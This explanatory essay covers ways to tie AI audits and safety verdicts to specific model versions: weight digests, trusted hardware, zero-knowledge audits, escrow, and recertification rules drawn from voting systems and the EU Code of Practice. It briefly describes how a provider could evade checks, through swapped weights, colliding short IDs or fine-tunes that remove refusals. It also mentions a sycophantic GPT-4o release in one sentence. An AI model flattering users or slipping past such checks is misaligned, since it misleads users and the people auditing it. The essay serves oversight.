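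On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. OpenMined's PySyft software coordinated the runs in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). The evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. According to the project's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the AI auditing organisation AVERI used a private version of MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

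Outside evaluators rarely have this protection. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that evaluators who use a company's API have to send their prompts to the company in plain text, and that companies almost never hand over weights instead. Hiding the prompts prevents a developer from training its next model on them. But if the developer never sees the failures, it can't correct them or dispute the verdicts, so the evaluators will have to disclose some of the model's acts afterwards.

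The pilot is better evidence of feasibility than the Nitro prototype, since it used a commercial closed model on GPUs. But Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, so the pilot doesn't show that the method works for the largest models. Google also owned both the model and the cloud, which matters because physical access makes attacks on TEEs easier. The two evaluations cover the audit stage, so users of Gemini would also need evidence with each answer that the service runs the evaluated weights.

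### Audits without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can connect an audit to a hidden model without any trusted chip. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, presented ZKAudit, an early system of this kind for deep neural networks. Unlike Attestable Audits, it also covers the training data:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to every training example.
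2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses the examples, so that the provider can't choose an order that steers the model.
3. For each batch of examples, the provider proves that it updated the weights correctly.
4. The provider publishes a commitment to the final weights.
5. Someone who wants an audit sends a function F. The provider publishes F(data, weights), with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

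F could check, for example, whether the training data contain a photographer's pictures, or whether a recommender system hides certain posts. Because the provider receives F only after making the commitment, it can't tailor the model to F.

The third step needed new mathematics, because training changes weights by tiny amounts. An earlier proof system rounded every division down, which loses many of these changes. To prove that b is the whole number nearest to a/c, ZKAudit checks that

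2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For a = 7 and c = 4, the solution is b = 2 and r = 2, since 14 + 4 = 8·2 + 2. Rounding down would have given b = 1. On three image models, rounding to the nearest number raised accuracy by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points compared with rounding down.

Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. An audit estimating an item's rank in a film recommender to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42. Narrowing the margin of error to one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59, because a margin one-fifth the size requires about 25 times as many samples. A copyright check on 1,020 flower pictures cost $108. An audit of how the recommender would have behaved after different training cost $8,456, because the provider had to prove the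 training twice.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name two main limits of ZKAudit. It reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't protect against poisoned data. A provider can commit to a dataset that contains harmful examples and correctly prove that it trained on them. They tested ZKAudit on image classifiers and a small recommender system, which are far simpler than a large language model. The provider also runs F itself and sees the test, so an evaluator can't keep a benchmark secret the way the Gemini pilot did.

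Newer systems such as *Sable* and FlashProve can prove the runs of large language models, but not their training. At *Sable*'s reported speed and price, an audit of 500 acts of 4,096 tokens each would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU, but *Sable* would not keep a closed model's weights secret. FlashProve would keep them secret, but by default it proves only a single token, which is enough for a multiple-choice test answered with one letter but not for a judgement on a whole reply.

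To connect the audit with the service, the proof for each answer has to use the same commitment to the weights as the proof of the audit. A user then only has to check the answer's proof and compare the two commitments, which are short.

### What closed services disclose now

No leading developer appears to publish digests of its closed models' weights as part of a normal release. Some companies have built related systems, mainly to protect users' privacy.

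Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and Apple presents it as extending the security of its devices to the cloud. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promises that a user's device will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The device refuses to connect if this check fails, so users don't have to compare digests themselves. Attestable Audits would need something similar, since few people would check a hardware report before using a service.

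According to the announcement reproduced in a ComputerBase post, Apple's transparency log holds measurements of all code running on the service, and the published software images include the operating system, applications and relevant executables. Neither description mentions model weights or safety test results. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple invites outsiders to inspect the software and offers rewards for reports of flaws.

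A log of code identifies the model only if the logged code also checks the weights. In *PCC* (2024), an analysis of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the security company Trail of Bits mentions an attack in which its researchers swapped a model's weights while the software was loading them. The analysis also repeats the cryptographer Matthew Green's question about how much of its machine-learning software Apple would release.

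*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that comes closer to an act record. The service runs a language model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. If the policy identifies each version by a digest and not just a name, an auditor can attach a verdict to a specific combination of the three.

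### An identity that outsiders can check later

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still commit itself to a claim that others will eventually be able to test. It would do three things:

1. Put a digest of each deployed version in the model's ID.
2. Run the tests for its system card (the report on a model's capabilities and risks that developers publish at release) inside a TEE, and record every input and output.
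3. Deposit an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow, with a neutral custodian, on terms that fix in advance when the public will receive it.

If the model's ID includes the digest, a developer can't change the model without changing the ID. A customer could request an exact version and get an error if the provider no longer runs it. The digest should cover the whole manifest, with separate digests for the system prompt and serving software.

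The ID also has to be long enough. If it contained only the first eight hexadecimal characters of the digest (32 bits), a dishonest developer could prepare 55,000 variants of a harmless model and 55,000 of a harmful one, and would have about an even chance of finding a harmless and a harmful variant with the same ID. Services can display a shortened ID, but software should compare all 64 characters.

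Readers of a system card can't confirm that the developer tested the version it released, or that it reported every run. A TEE can sign a record of each test run and log the total number of runs, but the developer has to announce the tests beforehand so that it can't discard a bad series and start again. When transcripts are too dangerous to publish, such as answers about biological weapons, the developer can publish commitments to them and open these only to a regulator.

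Until the provider releases the weights, outsiders have to rely on TEEs, zero-knowledge proofs or auditors with access to the weights. After the release, anyone with suitable hardware can hash the files, rerun the system-card tests and check old conversations. If the provider had served a different model, customers would have signed records that the released weights can't reproduce. Checking conversations this way works only if the provider has recorded the batch sizes and other conditions needed for an exact replay, and customers have kept their records.

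The custodian should verify the deposit when it arrives, because the developer could otherwise deposit useless files. A TEE can do this without showing the weights to anyone. It hashes the model, encrypts it and signs a statement that the encrypted copy contains the files with that digest. The statement does not prove that the service used those files to answer users, which is why the saved conversations matter.

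The hardest decision is when to release. One possible condition is that public models match or exceed the escrowed model in every dangerous capability the developer tracks, so that the release would add little risk. Someone has to judge whether that has happened, and the developer has an interest in saying it hasn't. Even an outdated model may contain trade secrets or personal data from its training, and attackers could study it for weaknesses that its successors share. Releasing the model to several independent auditors instead would avoid much of this risk, but the public would have to trust their findings.

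### Registering checkpoints with an independent body

Developers can also send digests to an independent body before a model reaches the public. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes this as an example rule for an agreement between rival countries. MIRI is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Under the rule, developers would commit to all checkpoints, their intermediate training data, and the scaffolds (the software that connects a model to tools and tasks). The body would receive the commitments but not the content. Another example rule would require approval before any deployment, including use inside the company, possibly after a standard set of tests.

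Claude Mythos Preview improved between checkpoints and GPT-6 Astra depended on its harness, which are good reasons to register both checkpoints and harnesses. The digests take up almost no space, but a developer can open a commitment only if it still has the original content. A thousand checkpoints of 2.3 terabytes each would fill 2.3 petabytes, so a practical rule would have to specify which checkpoints developers must keep and for how long.

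A register doesn't show which checkpoint a data centre is running. To check this, Cankaya proposes taps, simple devices that hash all traffic on the cables to and from the servers. Only the hashes leave the building. An inspector later picks some of them at random, and the operator has to produce the original data in an isolated room. There, each side's own computer reruns the model under the conditions the operator declared and checks whether the model was approved. The computers release a result only if they agree.

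If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the cause could be fraud, a flipped bit in memory or a bug in the checking software, and the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell which. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to measure the false alarm rate and agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or an innocent error could end the agreement. Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks for criticism, and no country has adopted it.

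### Secrecy, updates and trust in hardware

Developers might object that publishing digests shows competitors how often a model changes and whether two products share one. The digests reveal almost nothing about the weights themselves, because nobody can guess them. A developer that considers its release schedule sensitive could give plain digests to an independent body and publish only commitments made with fresh random values, but this would also hide model changes from users.

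Escrow is a more serious risk because it creates another copy of the weights that someone could steal. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that developers guard weights because they are expensive to produce and because of concerns about national security and misuse. Some developers may even restrict access within the company.

The developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among several custodians. In a standard method, it picks a random curve f(x) = k + ax + bx², where k is the key, and gives each of five custodians one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore k, but two dishonest custodians who pool their points learn nothing about k, because every possible key has a curve that passes through both points. The actual calculation uses remainders after division by a prime, as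 the proof systems do. A thief who steals the encrypted copy can't read it without obtaining three of the points.

Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle for human review than for hashing or automated tests. Even a very large model takes minutes to hash, and if each component has its own digest, updating the serving software doesn't change the digest of the weights. Automated tests are cheap for a small model. Generating 500 answers of 400 tokens each would cost $11.60 and take 30 hours in the Nitro prototype, or 24 cents and about 17 minutes at the prototype's GPU speed. Human review costs far more, and a company that updates its service every week can't wait for a panel to read 500 conversations each time.

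Trust in hardware is harder to replace. In the Nitro prototype, users have to trust Amazon, which makes the security hardware and owns the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each stage on several makers' TEEs, so that users can choose which to trust. They acknowledge that this weakens secrecy, because one broken TEE is enough to leak the weights or the tests. Suppose each of three types has an independent 5% chance of being broken. If users accept a result only when it matches on all three, an attacker has about a 0.01% chance of being able to forge one. The chance of a leak rises from 5% with one type to 14% with three.

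Cankaya considers even several commercial makers insufficient for rival governments, since a state might compromise them or their suppliers. The design therefore relies on each side's own computers and controls what passes between them with simple optical parts that both sides can inspect. An ordinary business customer probably doesn't need this much protection. For a customer more worried about a careless provider than a hostile state, a report from one maker's TEE is already much stronger evidence than a product name.

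## When a changed model needs a new judgement

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot sends a digest with every answer, and the digest stops matching the one recorded with the judgement. The provider may have corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt or installed a newly trained model. The mismatch shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters.

The separate fields in the act record help a little, because if only `system_prompt` differs, the weights are the same. But correcting "leaflt" to "leaflet" and deleting "not" from "do not exceed the stated dose" both change that field, and only the second puts customers at risk. Someone has to decide, preferably in advance, which changes require a new judgement.

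### Three policies

Write d for the digest of the system that the reviewer judged and d′ for the digest of the system now running. A reviewer could adopt any of these policies:

- Strict. The verdict applies only if d′ = d.
- Listed changes. The verdict applies if a chain of signed statements leads from d to d′ and every step is a kind of change on a published list.
- Retest. The verdict applies if a fresh test finds that the new system's behaviour is within a stated tolerance of the old system's.

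Suppose the pharmacy's provider makes three changes in a year. In May it patches a security hole in the serving code that let one customer read another's messages. In July it switches to a 4-bit copy of the model to save money. In September it fine-tunes that copy by training an adapter on 20,000 past conversations.

| | Strict | Listed changes | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Verdict ends | Verdict stands if the patch meets the list's conditions | Verdict stands if the test finds no important difference |
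| Quantised copy | Verdict ends | Verdict stands if the list includes this rounding method | Verdict stands if failures stay within the tolerance |
| Fine-tune | Verdict ends | Verdict ends, unless the list includes fine-tuning | Depends on whether the test covers what changed |
| Typical error | Ending a verdict over a harmless change | Accepting a harmful change of a permitted kind | Missing a rare but serious failure |

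The strict policy never carries a verdict over to a worse model, and nobody has to argue about what counts as a small change. But in May the provider would have to choose between leaving the hole open until the reviewers finish and running patched software without a verdict. Customers are better off with the patch, so the provider would lose its verdict for doing the right thing. The policy also produces many false alarms. If a provider makes 100 updates a year and two of them matter, users will probably stop reading the warnings before either of those two arrives.

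A list could let a patch through without a new review if the provider replays the 500 acts the reviewer approved and every token matches. A patch that doesn't change the model's calculation should reproduce those outputs bit for bit, so any difference would send it to a reviewer. This check covers only the conditions under which the provider recorded the acts. The effect of Anthropic's compiler bug in 2025 depended on the batch size, so a replay at other batch sizes could have missed it.

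The quantised copy is harder to list as a change that needs no new judgement, because proving how a program rounded the weights doesn't prove how the copy behaves. Listing the rounding method anyway relies on most copies being harmless, and a dishonest developer can look for one that isn't. "Fine-tuning" is too broad to list, since it covers both teaching a model the names of new medicines and training it to stop refusing. A narrower entry, such as fine-tuning on data the reviewer has read, would still carry some risk, because further training can weaken refusals on subjects that the data doesn't mention.

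Permitted changes can also combine to do harm. Suppose one update moves a dosage warning from the chat template to the default system prompt, and a later update lets each pharmacy write its own system prompt. Each update might pass alone, but together they can remove the warning. A list of permitted changes should therefore limit how many updates can rely on an earlier verdict before someone tests the whole system again.

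A retest measures behaviour directly, but a precise comparison needs many prompts. Suppose the original fails on a share p = 2% of prompts, and the tolerance δ is one percentage point. The reviewer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by δ, and an 80% chance of passing one that is as good as the original. A standard approximation for the number of independent prompts per version is

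n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / δ²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. This gives about 2,400 prompts. A tolerance of a tenth of a point needs 100 times as many. The reviewer can save some by giving both versions the same prompts, since they will agree on most of them. Even a large test would pass a fine-tune that gives dangerous advice about one medicine if no prompt mentions that medicine.

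Small losses can also accumulate. If each version's failure rate only has to stay within one percentage point of the previous version's, ten updates that each add 0.9 points could all pass while raising the rate from 2% to 11%. Comparing every version with the one the reviewer originally judged prevents this, as long as the provider keeps the original in working order.

The best rule is probably a mixture of a list with a replay condition for the patch, a retest for the quantised copy, and a new review for the fine-tune. An unfavourable verdict, such as a finding that a model is dangerous, should instead apply to every model derived from the original until a new test shows that the developer has fixed the fault. Otherwise, a developer could escape the verdict by flipping a single bit.

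### How voting machines are recertified

American voting systems already operate under a mixed rule. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems after accredited laboratories have tested them. Manufacturers take part voluntarily, but some states require federal certification. Under the EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*, a certificate covers a system in a specific configuration and does not certify any component for use outside it. The same principle would stop a provider from applying a verdict on a whole chatbot to the weights alone.

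The certificate depends on a trusted build, which is the software compiled from the tested source code under controlled conditions. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023) requires the laboratory to deposit items with the commission before final certification, including the source code and its file signatures, the executable code and a detailed description of the build environment.

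Anyone with access to a voting machine can hash its software and compare the result with the values held by the Election Assistance Commission (EAC). The EAC's *HRT-01720* (2025) records a change to the written instructions for doing this on Verity Vanguard 1.0. The new instructions produce output that is easier to compare by hand with the hashes in the EAC's national repository. Even this change to the instructions needed the EAC's approval.

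It went through as an engineering change order, which the Election Assistance Commission's *Engineering Change Orders* (2025) reserves for changes that are minor in nature and effect. The manual adds that a minor software change should update a discrete component without altering the counting or tally logic, the accuracy or the overall configuration. It should also be small enough for a laboratory to review in less than about 100 hours. If a change has a reasonable and identifiable potential to affect the system's performance and compliance, it isn't minor. The procedure has four steps:

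1. The manufacturer describes the change, the reason for it, and why it believes the change is minor.
2. A laboratory makes its own decision and explains it in writing.
3. If the laboratory agrees, it sends the EAC its endorsement with the validated hashes, trusted builds and version numbers of all the software modules that changed.
4. The EAC approves the change in writing or treats it as a modification. The manufacturer can't install it before approval.

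When a manufacturer modifies a certified voting system, the laboratory must test the parts that changed, then the parts the change might have affected, then the whole system. A manufacturer that installs an unapproved change can lose the system's certificate and its own registration with the US Election Assistance Commission.

The manual also provides for emergencies. If a system can't run in an approaching election without a modification, and there is no time for full testing, the manufacturer and the state's election officials can request a waiver up to five days before the vote. The manufacturer must do as much testing as it can and attest that the modification works properly, and a laboratory tests the modification after the election. An AI provider could similarly install an urgent security patch at once and submit it for review by a fixed deadline.

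The EAC can require new tests of an unchanged system if newly discovered threats show that the original tests were insufficient. A judgement about an AI model needs the same provision. If someone discovers a new way to make a model ignore its instructions, every digest will still match, but the old tests will no longer be enough.

Some of these details may be out of date. The Election Assistance Commission released version 3.1 of both manuals for public comment in *Testing and Certification Program Manuals* (2024), and its *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 9 March 2026.

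### What carries over to AI

The most useful part of the precedent is that the manufacturer can propose that a change is minor, but the laboratory and the EAC decide. The hashes identify exactly which files they approved. An AI provider that classified its own updates would have an incentive to call them minor.

The test for what counts as a minor change is harder to apply to model weights. Engineers can find the code that counts votes and check that a patch doesn't change it, but nobody can reliably identify the weights that make a chatbot give safe medical advice, and a change to any weight might affect any answer. The test works better for the software around the model, where engineers can often tell whether a patch changes the text that reaches the model or the way the software picks tokens.

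Hardware changes also matter more for language models than for voting systems. In May 2023 the Election Assistance Commission approved newer Dell servers for the ClearVote 2.3 voting system because the old ones had gone out of production. The manufacturer had described the upgrade as "de minimis". Vote counts are whole numbers, so a new server that works properly will reach the same total. A language model on a new type of GPU may round differently and choose another word, so a provider that changes its GPUs should at least retest the model.

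The EAC's pace would be too slow for an AI service that changes every week, since a hundred hours is two and a half weeks of work for one person. Election officials also have the machines and can hash the software themselves. Customers of a hosted chatbot can't, so they would need a hardware report or other proof that the approved build is the one answering them.

### The hash in the European form

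The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, with enforcement due to start a year later. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

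The Code's *Model Documentation Form* has a row for evidence of a model's authenticity. The form's examples are "a secure hash if binaries are distributed" and, for a service, the address of its endpoint. The provider must supply this evidence only "where available".

A hosted model's address shows where users send their requests but not which model handles them. The provider can replace the weights, the system prompt and the serving software, and the address in the form will still be correct. A digest of the manifest would at least be a specific claim that an auditor could check.

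The evidence also reaches few people. The form lists three possible recipients: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and downstream providers, which are companies that build the model into their own products. The model's name is for all three, but the authenticity row is ticked only for the AI Office and the national authorities. Even the authorities receive the information only if the AI Office requests it and needs it for a specific task. A pharmacy that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is therefore entitled to the model's name but not automatically to the hash.

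The pharmacy could ask for the hash as additional information. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* describes a duty to answer such requests, normally within 14 days. But the duty covers only what a downstream provider needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own obligations under the Act. The model's provider could argue that the hash isn't needed for either purpose.

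The chapter also exempts most models released under free and open-source licences, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Anyone can download and hash the exempt models' files, so the suggestion of a secure hash doesn't apply to many of the models it would suit best.

When a provider releases an updated version of a model, it has to update the documentation and keep the earlier documents until ten years after the model went on the market. It doesn't have to keep the earlier weights, so the old documents may contain a hash of weights that no longer exist.

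### When developers must update a safety report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also circulated as *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the most advanced models on the European market. A developer that signs it must send the AI Office a model report before release. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer therefore decides in advance, at least in part, how much can change before the model needs a new judgement.

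The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The chapter's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
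- new research that casts doubt on the original tests.

If the developer deliberately causes such a change, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. It can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of changes.

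For the three changes in the example, these rules give results closest to those of the retest policy. The security patch would normally need no new report. The quantised copy and the fine-tune would each need one only if the developer had reason to expect a material difference, although the chapter lists further training as an example of what can cause such a difference.

This trigger is weak because it depends on what the developer believes. OpenAI had expected only a subtle effect from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so under a rule like this it might have seen no reason to update a report until users complained.

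The chapter also has an explicit tolerance rule. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and so avoid some duties, including outside evaluation. It can do so only if, for each risk, it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur. The model must score no higher than the reference model on light capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. There must also be no known difference in its capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

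The benchmarks would not detect a fine-tune that removes refusals, because the model can remain as capable as before. Only the last condition addresses this case, and it covers only known or reasonably foreseeable problems. A developer that never tested refusals after fine-tuning might not know they had changed.

The rule protects better against small losses that add up. Except for models on the market before the chapter appeared, a reference model must have completed the full risk assessment. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to build a long chain in which each lightly tested model serves as the reference for the next. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the duties it skipped.

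None of the chapter's measures on model reports requires a digest. The report must describe the model's versions, include the system prompt, and contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples are close to act records, but without digests a reader can't tie them to particular weights. The samples are meant to help readers interpret the results rather than to measure a failure rate. If all five were acceptable, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation that gave 0.6% for 500 acts.

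The chapter also defines "model" broadly enough to include versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, so one report may cover many digests. This helps a regulator who wants to see all the risks of a product family together. A customer who wants to know whether the tests covered the version they are using would need the digest of each version tested.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer's own rules. It draws mainly on the chapter and partly on SB 53, California's law on transparency in advanced AI, and has a separate section on updating model reports.

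### When someone else modifies the model

The company that changes a model often isn't the one that trained it. If the pharmacy fine-tunes another company's model, it may become the provider of the modified model under the AI Act. According to Oliver and Bommasani's chapter, the pharmacy would then have to document only the modification. The EAC requires more of a voting-machine manufacturer, whose laboratory must also test the parts that a change might have affected. Under a similar rule, a fine-tuned language model might need testing on every kind of answer, because fine-tuning could affect them all.

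The form also identifies the original model loosely. A company that modifies a model has to list the original's name and, if the original had several versions, which version it used. If the entry included the original's manifest digest, an auditor could confirm which model the company had started from.

The difficult legal question is how large a modification must be before these duties apply. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, arrange possible changes on a scale. At the low end, a company only writes its own prompts. Further up, it adjusts settings such as temperature, supplies its own documents or fine-tunes the model. At the top, it uses distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

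Hacker and Holweg propose a test that considers both how much computing power was used to modify a model and whether the modification creates or increases a risk. The risk assessment is essential because a threshold based on computing power alone would miss a small adapter that removes a model's refusals. But assessing risk requires judgement, and two companies might reach different conclusions about the same adapter.

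The classification also affects who pays for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules. If a fine-tuned chatbot then gives dangerous advice, someone has to work out whether the original model or the modification was at fault. They point out that if the original is still available, testers can give it the same input and see whether the problem appears there too.

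Digests would make that comparison more reliable. If the act record lists the original weights and the adapter separately, both companies can confirm that they are testing the right files. They can then run the original with and without the adapter, using the recorded prompt and settings. If the dangerous advice appears only with the adapter across many runs, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. If it also appears without the adapter, investigators should review the verdicts on the original model and on other products built from the same weights. Hacker and Holweg also recommend a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. If every entry included a digest, the database could help investigators find those other products.
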